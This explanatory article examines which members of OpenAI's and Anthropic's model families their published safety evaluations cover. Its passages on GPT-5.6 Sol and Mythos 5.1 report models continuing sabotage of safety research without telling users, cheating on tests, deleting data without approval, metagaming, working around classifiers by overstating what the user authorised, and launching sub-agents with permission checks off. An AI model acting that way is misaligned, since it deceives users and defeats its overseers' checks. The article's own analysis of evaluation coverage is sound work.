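# Which Members of an AI Model Family Published Safety Evaluations Cover

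## What is a model family, and what do its safety evaluations measure?

A model family is a group of AI models that a developer releases under one name or generation and that differ in size, setting or purpose. Around a release, large developers test whether their models could help someone cause severe harm, whether they withstand misuse and whether they behave as intended. A developer can run such a test on every member of a family, on a few or on one.

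OpenAI's GPT-6 family is a typical case. OpenAI released its flagship, meaning the most capable model it generally offers, as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). On September 22 it added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Businesses that build on these models pay by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra*. The corresponding prices are $2 and $10 for Sol, and $0.10 and $0.50 for Luna, according to Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs* (2026).

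Each of the three names can cover more than one version. A version here means any distinct thing that a developer can serve to a user. Versions can differ in size, specialist training, release date, reasoning effort, parallel test-time compute, harness and safeguard settings. Versions that differ in size, specialist training or release date normally have different weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Reasoning effort, parallel compute, the harness and most safeguard settings change how the developer runs the model without changing its weights.

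### Versions with different weights

A model with more weights needs more arithmetic for every token, so it costs more to run. Given similar training, it usually also does better on hard tasks. Developers seldom publish the number of weights in their commercial models, so buyers infer how the models rank in size from prices and descriptions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does call Terra and Luna the "smaller" models of the previous generation.

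Developers make specialist models by training an existing model further on one field, such as medicine or computer security. Some of these models never reach the general public. For example, Google offers Flash Cyber only to security defenders it has vetted, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* by the analyst firm Futurum Group.

Release date matters because developers keep replacing their models. GPT-6.1 Sol followed GPT-6 Sol within days, and GPT-6.1 Terra, a new middle tier, arrived on October 26, as Schenck (2026) reported in *GPT-6.1 Terra makes a strong case for being OpenAI's best bang*. Terra's standard prices are half those of GPT-6.1 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra*. OpenAI released two more models on November 17, described in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. That makes at least seven models with GPT-6 in their names in under eleven weeks. A newer model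 can cost less than an older one. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, put the new Astra at 80% of the old one's price.

Names can hide such changes. A snapshot is the state of a model's weights at one date, and OpenAI lets customers lock in a snapshot so that behavior stays constant. An alias is a name that points to a model. The alias "gpt-5.6" sends requests to Sol, according to OpenAI's developer page *GPT-5.6 Sol*, so a customer can use this member of the family without typing its name.

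### Versions that share their weights

Current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and the reasoning effort setting controls how long they do so. GPT-6 Astra has five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Willison asked GPT-6.2 Astra to draw a pelican riding a bicycle and paid about 12 cents at high effort and 89 cents at max.

Parallel test-time compute means running several attempts at the same question at once and then selecting or combining the results. This can raise scores because one good attempt may be enough. Developers often sell extra computing of either sort as a premium mode, such as OpenAI's Pro or Google's Deep Think. In GPT-5.6, Pro is a setting on the ordinary model, according to the developer notes in the forum post *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*. It uses more tokens at the same price per token, and the customer sets reasoning effort separately. The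 notes list three models and six effort levels, which makes 36 configurations with Pro on or off if every combination is available. That total excludes the "ultra" mode mentioned in MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna in Limited Preview* (2026), which hands parts of complex work to sub-agents.

A higher price does not always buy more thinking. Fast mode doubles the price of GPT-5.6 Sol and makes it up to 2.5 times faster, "with no change in intelligence", according to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*.

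The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and permissions. Changing the harness can matter as much as changing the model. Willison noted that on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the default harness and 99.9% in one that OpenAI built. OpenAI's harness kept the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, so the model could reuse earlier work. A harness can also turn a model into a different product. OpenAI's "dots" are agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, but each has its own cloud computer and browser and keeps working across email, text messages and Slack without waiting for the next instruction.

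What a customer can get from the same weights depends on the safeguard settings. Developers place classifiers around a model. These are smaller programs that scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Developers can loosen or tighten the safeguards by account. Members of OpenAI's trusted-access program for cybersecurity get fewer refusals when they do authorized defensive work. OpenAI also trained Astra so that the company can make it more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

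### How developers make smaller models, and why

A developer can train a small model separately, using the same stages as for a large one but with fewer weights to adjust. It can also distill the small model from a large one. To do this, the developer gives the large model, called the teacher, many prompts and records its outputs, then trains the small model, called the student, to reproduce them.

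The recorded outputs may be finished answers or the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. The probabilities hold more information. If the teacher completes a sentence about the capital of France with 90% on "Paris" and 6% on "Lyon", the student can also learn which wrong answers are near misses. Training on these probabilities lowers −Σ p(y) log q(y), where p(y) is the teacher's probability for token y and q(y) is the student's. The sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. Because the student learns from the teacher's behavior on prompts that the developer chose, it may not pick up a habit that those prompts never bring out.

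Developers can combine the two methods, and outsiders often cannot tell which one they used. OpenAI describes Sol and Luna as using "the same types of data and training" as Astra, which would fit either method.

Developers offer small models mostly because they are cheaper to use. At GPT-6 list prices, a job made up of many short requests that reads a million tokens in total and writes 200,000 costs $20 with Astra, $4 with Sol and 20 cents with Luna. An agent may call a model hundreds of times in one task and resend much of the same text each time, so, as Franzen points out, a business has to ask whether every step needs the best model. OpenAI aims Luna at summaries, data extraction and simple questions, Sol at recurring work such as building features and reviewing code, and Astra at the hardest projects. The cheaper models are meant for high-volume work, and a buyer may well use several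 models in one workflow.

### Three kinds of safety test

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example in biology or cybersecurity. In ExploitBench, which OpenAI uses, the model receives a description of a known software flaw, the source code and the patch that fixed it, but no working attack. The score reflects how far the model gets toward a working attack, up to being able to run any code on the target.

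The purpose is to find the upper limit of ability, so the test should use the most capable version: the strongest weights at the highest effort, in the best harness, with as much parallel computing as users can buy. If a model refuses to write an attack, the test doesn't show whether it could have written one. Developers therefore sometimes test a "helpful-only" version, trained to comply with requests that the public version would refuse. If the strongest version cannot do the harmful thing, weaker ones presumably cannot either. This assumes that the versions rank the same in the tested field as they do overall, but a specialist model can outperform a generally stronger one in its own field.

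A safeguard evaluation tests whether a model refuses harmful requests or its filters block them, including under attack. The usual attack is a jailbreak, a prompt written to make the model comply with requests it was trained to refuse. In one of OpenAI's tests, an automated attacker converses with the model and changes tactics based on its answers. With a limit of *n* attempts, the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them.

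That strict scoring rule magnifies small differences between versions. Suppose that one version resists 99% of attempts, another resists 95%, and the attempts are independent. The first has about a 37% chance of resisting all of 100 attempts (0.99 to the power of 100), and the second has about a 0.6% chance. An attacker who can choose among versions will choose the least robust one, so that is the version to test. The resulting harm still depends on what that version can do, since a weak model that complies may provide little help. For this reason, OpenAI adapted its GPT-5.6 safeguards to each model's abilities. It equipped Sol and Terra with classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an answer midway. When safeguards differ like this, a result for one model does not show how another model with different safeguards would perform.

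A test's results also depend on whether it covers the model alone or the full product. OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests on the model without the classifiers used with it in the product. These tests can understate how well the product resists jailbreaks, but they isolate the effect of the model's training.

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model deceives, oversteps its permissions or pursues unintended goals when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. For example, OpenAI gives its models questions that normally call for a web search, breaks the search tool, and counts how often the final answer fails to mention that the tool was unavailable.

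An alignment evaluation should test whichever version behaves worst, but no one can know beforehand which one that is. A strong model may be better at finding a way around a restriction, while a weak one may lose track of the restriction halfway through a task. Longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity both to notice a rule and to rationalize breaking it. A developer can make a sensible guess about how versions rank on capability, but has to measure several of them to learn whether there is any ranking on alignment.

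### System cards and capability thresholds

Developers report these tests, along with a release's safeguards, in a system card, which some call a model card. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a common layout, with sections on training data; capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement; and threats and safeguards. Developers write these cards themselves and leave some details out. For example, the safeguards section for Sol and Luna summarizes an internal report, and OpenAI withholds further details partly because they could help attackers.

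Cards also change after publication. OpenAI added Sol and Luna to the Astra card as an appendix on September 22 and added dots a week later. One card may therefore cover several versions in unequal depth, and readers have to check which version each number refers to.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two such levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model, given suitable tools and access, can discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without a human directing each step. Because the Critical level requires safeguards even for use inside the company,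 OpenAI had to add encryption and constant monitoring to its own work with Astra.

Test scores inform this decision but don't determine it. For biology, OpenAI sets test scores that suggest a model has reached a given level, such as 80% on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting for the High level. Its internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. The decision applies to a particular model, so members of one family can fall on different sides of a threshold and have different safeguards.

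### Proxy results

A proxy result is a test result from one version of a model that a developer or reader uses as evidence about another, untested version. Using it this way always depends on an assumption about how the two versions compare. For example, OpenAI ran no separate tests for Critical biological capability on GPT-6 Luna because Luna had scored below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the High level. This reasoning depends on the assumption that a model that does worse on the easier High tests will do no better on the harder Critical tests.

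A developer may also use a looser link, arguing that two versions share their weights, that they went through similar training, or that an update changed too little to matter. How well these arguments support applying one version's results to another depends on the kind of test. Passing a dangerous-capability test means that the model could not do the harmful thing, so it is natural to argue that a weaker model would pass too. That argument doesn't support a claim that the weaker model resists jailbreaks, because a less capable model can be easier to trick.

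The grid below has model versions on one axis and tests on the other. Each cell can hold a full test, a partial test, a proxy result or nothing. A complete grid would need more columns for each harness and safeguard setting.

| | Flagship, highest effort | Flagship, lower effort | Premium mode | Smaller model | Specialist model | Updated release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous capability** | | | | | | |
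| **Safeguards** | | | | | | |
| **Alignment** | | | | | | |

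## Which of OpenAI's models do its system cards test?

OpenAI ran most of its own automated tests on all three GPT-5.6 models. Only the flagship, Sol, has capability and alignment results from outside evaluators, and only Sol went through the tests that estimate how a model behaves in ordinary use. In the September card for GPT-6, OpenAI extended more of its alignment tests to the smaller models, but the outside results again cover only the flagship.

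### GPT-5.6: Sol, Terra and Luna

In July 2026 OpenAI rated Sol, Terra and Luna High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. It had never before rated a family's smaller, faster models High in any category. Until then, limited testing of these models mattered less, because OpenAI did not consider them capable enough to need the safeguards that come with a High rating.

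In the table below, "no result" means that the card contains no result for that model. OpenAI may still have run the test privately.

| GPT-5.6 card, July 2026 | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous capability** | | | |
| Four biology tests for the High level | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Three biology tests for the Critical level | Tested | Judged below Critical | Judged below Critical |
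| Standard cyberattack tests | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Long search for flaws in real software | Tested | Carried over from Sol | Carried over from Sol |
| AI self-improvement tests | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Outside tests (SecureBio, Irregular, UK AISI, METR) | Tested | No result | No result |
| **Safeguards** | | | |
| Harmful requests in text and images | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Refusal of dangerous biology requests | Tested | Tested | Tested |
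| Malicious instructions hidden in web pages or files | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Automated search for universal jailbreaks | Tested | No result | No result |
| **Alignment** | | | |
| Protecting users' data, asking before risky actions | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Deployment simulation | Tested | No result | No result |
| Metagaming | Tested | No result | No result |
| Outside tests (UK AISI, Apollo Research) | Tested | No result | No result |

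The card's clearest proxy result concerns the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI tested Sol with VulnLMP, an evaluation in which the model looks for unknown flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including browsers. The harness lets the model follow many lines of investigation in parallel, and some of Sol's runs lasted days. Sol found credible memory flaws and in some cases gained limited control over the program, but it never built a complete working attack. OpenAI applied this finding to Terra and Luna because they are smaller and scored lower on proxy tests. One of these tests is its internal capture-the-flag set, 63 challenges in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string.

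The published scores support that ranking. Sol scored 96.7% on the capture-the-flag set, Terra scored between Sol and the older GPT-5.5, and Luna scored between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. The order was the same on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Terra or Luna could reach the Critical level only by beating Sol at the hardest version of a task after losing to it at the easier versions. That is unlikely, so the argument is a reasonable substitute for a test.

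On three of the four biology tests for High capability, the best of the new models passed the score that suggests this capability. All three models passed it on virology troubleshooting, and none did on questions about published laboratory protocols. Sol stayed below the threshold on all three tests for Critical capability, which involve protein and DNA design, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat any of the three models as Critical.

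The outside evaluators tested only Sol. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, tested two pre-release snapshots and a "railfree" version with its safeguards removed. It concluded that the model could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. The security company Irregular gave Sol 197 challenges that required finding unknown flaws in current products, and Sol solved 19. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had Sol attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Sol completed it in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. AISI also looked for sabotage of AI safety research. It confirmed none in ordinary research tasks, but when it placed Sol in tasks where sabotage had already begun, Sol actively continued it in about 1% of cases, the same rate as GPT-5.5, and usually didn't tell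 the user. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, found no sign of a substantially higher risk than in earlier models.

METR is a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI can complete on its own. It detected so much cheating by Sol, such as exploiting bugs in the test environment, that it did not consider its measurement robust. OpenAI suspects that it had trained Sol to be more persistent and that this sometimes led the model to break the rules of the task. OpenAI may have trained Terra and Luna in a similar way, but the card doesn't show whether they cheat as much.

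OpenAI's own estimates of model behavior in ordinary use also cover only Sol. In a deployment simulation, OpenAI takes past conversations that users had with GPT-5.5, removes the last answer, has Sol write a replacement and labels it automatically. Because the conversations are a roughly representative sample, OpenAI can use the results to forecast how often Sol will misbehave after release. For example, it expects about 8.6 of every 100,000 answers to violate its harassment policy. In a second simulation, which used coding work by OpenAI's staff, Sol rarely took seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, but it did so more often than GPT-5.5.

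OpenAI ran the content tests on all three models. It built them from cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Terra and Luna therefore have scores for hard cases but no forecast for everyday ones, even though OpenAI sells Luna for high-volume work. OpenAI says it limited the forecasting method to Sol for this card because it was still expanding its use of the method.

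Metagaming is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model, rather than about the task. It matters for every other alignment score because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave well only for that reason. Sol metagamed more often than GPT-5.5 on a suite of evaluations, but very rarely in deployment simulation. Without similar figures for Terra and Luna, readers can't judge how much to trust those models' good behavior in tests. In both generations, the tests of how far a model can shape its written reasoning didn't include Luna.

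It is harder to work out which models the safeguard tests cover, because OpenAI tailored the safeguards to each model. All three models have a two-stage filter. A fast classifier flags conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a second model examines the flagged conversations and blocks dangerous answers. For Sol and Terra, the first stage includes new classifiers that read the model's internal activity, while Luna has only an updated version of the older kind. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the filter caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. OpenAI did not break these figures down by model, so they don't show how much protection Luna loses without the newer classifiers.

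OpenAI reports a baseline only for Sol in its automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests without a redesign. With blocking off, Sol completed 83.0% of a set of cyberattack tasks under the best attack OpenAI found, about the same as without a jailbreak. With blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks at first and on none after OpenAI's fixes. AISI and four private red-teaming organizations also attacked the safeguards, but OpenAI does not specify which of the three models they used. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours, and expected further testing to find similar ones.

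### GPT-6: Astra, Sol and Luna

For GPT-6, OpenAI reported the results for Sol and Luna in section 11 of the Astra system card, an appendix that follows the order of the main text but omits some of its tests.

| GPT-6 Astra card, September 2026 | Astra | Sol | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous capability** | | | |
| Four biology tests for the High level | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Four biology tests for the Critical level | Tested | Tested | Exempted |
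| Five cyberattack tests | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Two AI self-improvement tests | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| **Safeguards** | | | |
| Harmful requests, including from users under 18 | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Jailbreaks, fixed and multi-turn | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Malicious instructions hidden in web pages or files | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Outside test of hidden instructions (Gray Swan) | Tested | No result | No result |
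| **Alignment** | | | |
| Six tests of obeying restrictions and honesty | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Simulated coding work inside OpenAI | Tested | Tested | No result |
| Realistic work environments | Tested | No result | No result |
| Metagaming | Tested | Partly tested | No result |
| Outside tests (UK AISI, Apollo Research) | Tested | No result | No result |

Coverage of the small models improved most in alignment. The six tests that all three models took measure whether a model

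- accepts a refusal from an automated reviewer;
- respects warnings;
- leaves alone a honeypot, a forbidden shortcut planted by the testers;
- reports its coding work truthfully;
- admits that its search tool is broken;
- ignores improper instructions from other agents on a message board.

OpenAI had revised five of these tests since early September, so it reran them on Astra, which makes the scores comparable across the family. In September it also ran several of them on GPT-5.6 Luna, adding alignment results that the model's July card lacked.

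The more elaborate tests do not cover the smaller models. OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Sol on 50,319 coding tasks and flagged 42 serious misbehaviors, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 4.76% of the tasks, compared with 8.83% for Astra. The appendix gives neither the misbehavior count nor the awareness rate for Luna. Another evaluation puts a model in a realistic workplace and checks for problems such as unauthorized transactions and lost data. OpenAI reports its results for Astra and for the dots agents that run on Astra, but not for Sol or Luna.

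Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, but OpenAI kept GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at High. The appendix has no VulnLMP results for either model. Instead, OpenAI reasoned that GPT-6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on automated tests and that GPT-6 Luna did worse than GPT-6 Sol. Luna's rating therefore seems to depend, through these two comparisons, on a direct test of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the previous generation.

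Most of the scores fit this reasoning. On Sandbox Bench, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol each succeeded on 1 of 22 targets, and Astra succeeded on 10. On an internal test with recently disclosed flaws, Astra scored 31.5%, GPT-6 Sol 5.5% and Luna zero. The comparison between the two Sols is less clear. GPT-5.6 Sol had the higher maximum on ExploitGym, 30.3% against 22.1%, but it used far more tokens, and GPT-6 Sol did better at equal token counts. The appendix doesn't show what GPT-6 Sol could do with more computing, such as a Pro mode might give it.

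OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol and Luna the same set of safeguards as GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna and refers readers to the July card for details. It tested how often the new models themselves refuse dangerous requests, but section 11 has no new figures for the filters around them. This is a real gap for Sol, because the old results can't show how well the new classifiers it needs will work. OpenAI explained in July that it has to train and tune separate classifiers to read each model's internal activity, because activity patterns differ between models.

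### Luna's exemption from the Critical biology tests

OpenAI exempted GPT-6 Luna because of its lower scores on the High tests. Written out in full, the argument has four steps.

1. GPT-5.6 Sol took the Critical tests and stayed below every threshold.
2. GPT-6 Luna scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on each of the four High tests.
3. A model that does worse on the High tests will not do better on the Critical tests.
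4. GPT-6 Luna would therefore also stay below the Critical thresholds.

The first step is correct. OpenAI had replaced some of the Critical tests since July, but the September card includes GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the new set, and all four scores are on the safe side of the threshold.

The scores for the second step come from two different cards.

| High test | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
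|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.5% | 50.6% | 49.1% |
| Questions on published protocols | 54% | 43.5% | 44.4% | 34.9% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | At most 84.1% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| Troubleshooting of unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.0% | 45.3% | 38.6% |

Luna scored clearly below GPT-5.6 Sol on three tests, by 6 to 10 percentage points. The comparison on the tacit knowledge test is less certain. In the July card, OpenAI named Terra as the best of the new models on that test, at 84.1%, so Sol can't have scored higher. But that figure counts every refusal as a correct answer, so that refusals are not mistaken for a lack of knowledge. OpenAI does not state in the appendix whether it adjusted Luna's 69.2% in the same way. The adjustment raised GPT-5.4's score from 65% to 83.8%, so if Luna's figure is unadjusted, refusals could account for some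 of the 15-point gap between Luna and Terra. OpenAI notes, in connection with jailbreaks, that Luna may refuse more requests in general, including legitimate ones.

The third step is an assumption, which GPT-6 Sol's results can help check. That model did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on the virology test and the unpublished protocols, and about one point better on the published ones. If the High tests predicted the Critical tests exactly, it should have done worse on most of those too, but each model did better on two of the four. GPT-6 Sol was slightly better at predicting which altered virus shells would package properly (0.534 against 0.529) and at a screening task on how coronaviruses enter cells (0.463 against 0.43), and it narrowly beat Astra on both. It was worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at predicting protein function and at a task on viruses that infect bacteria. Some differences in ranking are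 to be expected, because the High tests are questions about laboratory work, whereas the Critical tests involve biological design and prediction.

The conclusion about Luna is probably still correct, because no model came very close to a threshold. The best score on the virus-shell test was GPT-6 Sol's 0.534, against a threshold of 0.600. The best on protein function was Astra's 0.40, against a threshold of 0.60. To reach a threshold, Luna would have to outdo every larger model by a wide margin on at least one task. This distance supports the inference more than the ranking that OpenAI cites, and the inference would weaken if future models scored closer to the thresholds. Luna costs a hundredth as much per token as Astra, so OpenAI could have run the four tests on it with little spending on computing.

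### Later releases and specialist models

OpenAI has published a document for nearly every later version, but the type varies. The recent entries on its *Deployment safety* page include full system cards, addenda to older cards and one standalone update.

| Version | Document |
|---|---|
| GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1 mini (July 8) | One full card for both |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber (August 10) | None at release, card promised for later |
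| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, updated (October 7) | Separate update |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (October 26) | Addendum to the Astra card |
| GPT-6 Luna, updated again (October 29) | Addendum |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (November 17) | One full card for both |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Full card |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | Addendum |
| GPT-Live-1.1 | Full card |

None of these titles includes GPT-6.1 Sol, which came out between the September appendix and the Terra addendum. The October 7 update may cover it under the older name.

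That update, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), repeats much of the September appendix, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, hidden instructions and health. Its section on obeying restrictions includes the tests with the automated reviewer and the warnings but not the honeypot. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers Terra, includes the honeypot and otherwise follows the September appendix closely. An addendum can thus be about as broad as the appendix that introduced Sol and Luna, so readers can infer little from the label about how much testing it contains.

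To find out what OpenAI has tested on the current Luna, for example, a reader has to combine four documents. The appendix to Astra's card contains Luna's first GPT-6 results, and the main part of that card describes the tests. The GPT-5.6 card describes Luna's safeguards and gives the scores behind its biology exemption. Two more documents followed in October, and the reader has to work out which earlier results they replaced.

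OpenAI returned to a full system card with GPT-6.2. The card's contents list shows separate sections for the High and Critical biology tests, the Critical cybersecurity tests and the High self-improvement tests. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that Astra is rated High in self-improvement and Sol is below that level, while both models are rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry.

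Results from an earlier release can quickly go out of date as a proxy for a later release with the same name, as Sol's cybersecurity ratings show. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol below Critical on September 22 and rated GPT-6.2 Sol Critical eight weeks later. A customer who assumed that the September rating still applied to "Sol" would have underestimated its cybersecurity capability by one level.

Outside testing still concentrates on the flagship. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers only Astra. It describes an early variant, tested with the external filters off, that rarely refused requests for help evading the screening of DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the flaw was in one layer of protection, but it took an outside evaluator to report it.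 AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) summarizes results for the two Astras, which broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, and for GPT-5.6 Sol, which never did. The summary does not include GPT-6.2 Sol, although OpenAI also rates it Critical.

OpenAI's system cards have covered its specialist models less consistently. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a cybersecurity model for approved defenders, in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). The Next Web reported that OpenAI rated the model High, below Critical, and planned to publish its system card later. Defenders therefore received the rating before the evidence for it. Sol's card was a poor substitute because the two models have different strengths. The Next Web noted that GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at the narrow offensive task but worse at discovering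 vulnerabilities and writing reports on them. GPT-6 Cyber, the next specialist model in this line, has a full system card.

The voice models depend on proxy results in a different way. GPT-Live-1 is the default for paying users and GPT-Live-1 mini for free users, and both can pass difficult work to a larger OpenAI model. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports separate results for the two on spoken harmful requests, measured with this delegation switched on, as in the product. For severe risks, OpenAI relied mostly on argument. Its Safety Advisory Group decided that neither model could plausibly reach High in any category when working alone, and that delegated work would have the safeguards of the model that does it.

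OpenAI skipped the self-improvement tests for both voice models because they are less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several tests of general intelligence. This reasoning is less direct than the reasoning it used for Luna, since it compares general ability rather than performance in the relevant field. The conclusion is still easy to accept because the two voice models could not run code at launch, and an AI that cannot run code can do little AI research by itself.

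## Which Claude models do Anthropic's system cards test?

Anthropic publishes a separate system card for each tier of Claude, while OpenAI usually covers several models in one card. As a result, Anthropic reports some kinds of results for its middle tier, such as outside testing, that OpenAI reports only for its flagship. Anthropic's top-tier models, Fable and Mythos, share the same weights. Anthropic runs most of their safety tests on Mythos, which only approved customers can use directly.

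### Fable and Mythos

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organizations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through two verification programs.

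The safeguards can change which model answers a request. In Fable 5, released in June, requests that triggered the classifiers went to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Fable 5 scored like Mythos 5 on tests that did not trigger the classifiers and like Opus 4.8 on tests that did. Fable 5 therefore combined two models and a filter, and tests of Mythos 5 covered only one of these three parts.

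The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) went through the newest card section by section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The card covers biology, AI research, cybersecurity, harmful requests, agent safety, alignment and model welfare, and it includes outside tests by METR and the UK's AISI.

In one biology test, Anthropic gave participants Mythos 5.2 and 16 hours to work on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often misjudged how new an idea was. Some teams also had trouble with the product and its tools, so a better harness might have produced a higher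 score.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published ten weeks earlier, explains how the company chooses which of the two to test. Anthropic tests Mythos to measure the model's underlying capabilities and Fable to measure what general users experience. The table below lists the version named in the card's summary for each test.

| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card, September 2026 | Version tested |
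|---|---|
| **Dangerous capability** | |
| Biology and chemistry | Mythos |
| AI research | Mythos |
| Four cyberattack tests | Mythos |
| Covert influence campaigns | Mythos, helpful-only |
| **Safeguards** | |
| Harmful requests, in one message or several | Mythos |
| Malicious use of coding and computer agents | Mythos |
| Malicious instructions hidden in web pages or files | Mythos |
| Search for severe cybersecurity jailbreaks | Fable |
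| **Alignment** | |
| Automated behavioral audit | Mythos |
| Monitoring of use inside Anthropic | Mythos |
| Honesty under pressure | Mythos |
| Completing side tasks without detection | Mythos |

Mythos is the right choice for the dangerous-capability tests. It has the same weights as Fable and fewer restrictions, so Fable is very unlikely to do anything harmful that Mythos cannot. OpenAI's argument for Terra and Luna is weaker because it depends on ranking models with different weights.

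Results on everyday harmful requests should also mostly carry over, because Fable's additional safeguards concern a few high-risk fields. The alignment results are less certain to carry over. If a classifier routes part of a conversation to another model, that model's behavior also affects what the user sees. The 5.1 card has a section on the impact of this fallback behavior.

The fallback model also matters for security. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that every successful attack on Fable 5.1 in the card's tests ran on the fallback model. Testing Mythos alone would have missed those attacks. How much harm they could cause depends on what the fallback model can do, so that model's system card is part of the evidence about Fable.

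Anthropic monitors its own staff's work with Mythos 5.1, which provides evidence unavailable from staged tests. Anthropic found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases, the model launched sub-agents with their permission checks turned off. This behavior appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task. Staff may use the model differently from the public, so the rate for Fable's users could be higher or lower.

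### Opus, Sonnet and Haiku

Opus is the tier below Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, covers the same main risks as the Mythos 5.1 card: chemical and biological weapons, AI research, cybersecurity and misalignment. Anthropic put both models at CB-1, the level at which a model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Neither reached CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

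Anthropic based this decision on tests of Opus 5.5 itself, which it compared with Mythos 5.1. The two models differed only modestly across the tests, and Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Outside testers also examined Opus 5.5's ability to do AI research, and their findings agreed with Anthropic's.

The cybersecurity results show why separate testing was worthwhile, since an Opus model is not always weaker than a Mythos model. Opus 5.5 equaled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cybersecurity test in its card, three weeks after Mythos 5.1 came out as Anthropic's strongest model in that field.

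Sonnet 5.5, from the next tier down, came out in September with its own system card. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, which summarizes the company's safety documents, describes the model as a faster, cheaper complement to Opus 5.5, best at well-defined everyday tasks (Anthropic, 2026).

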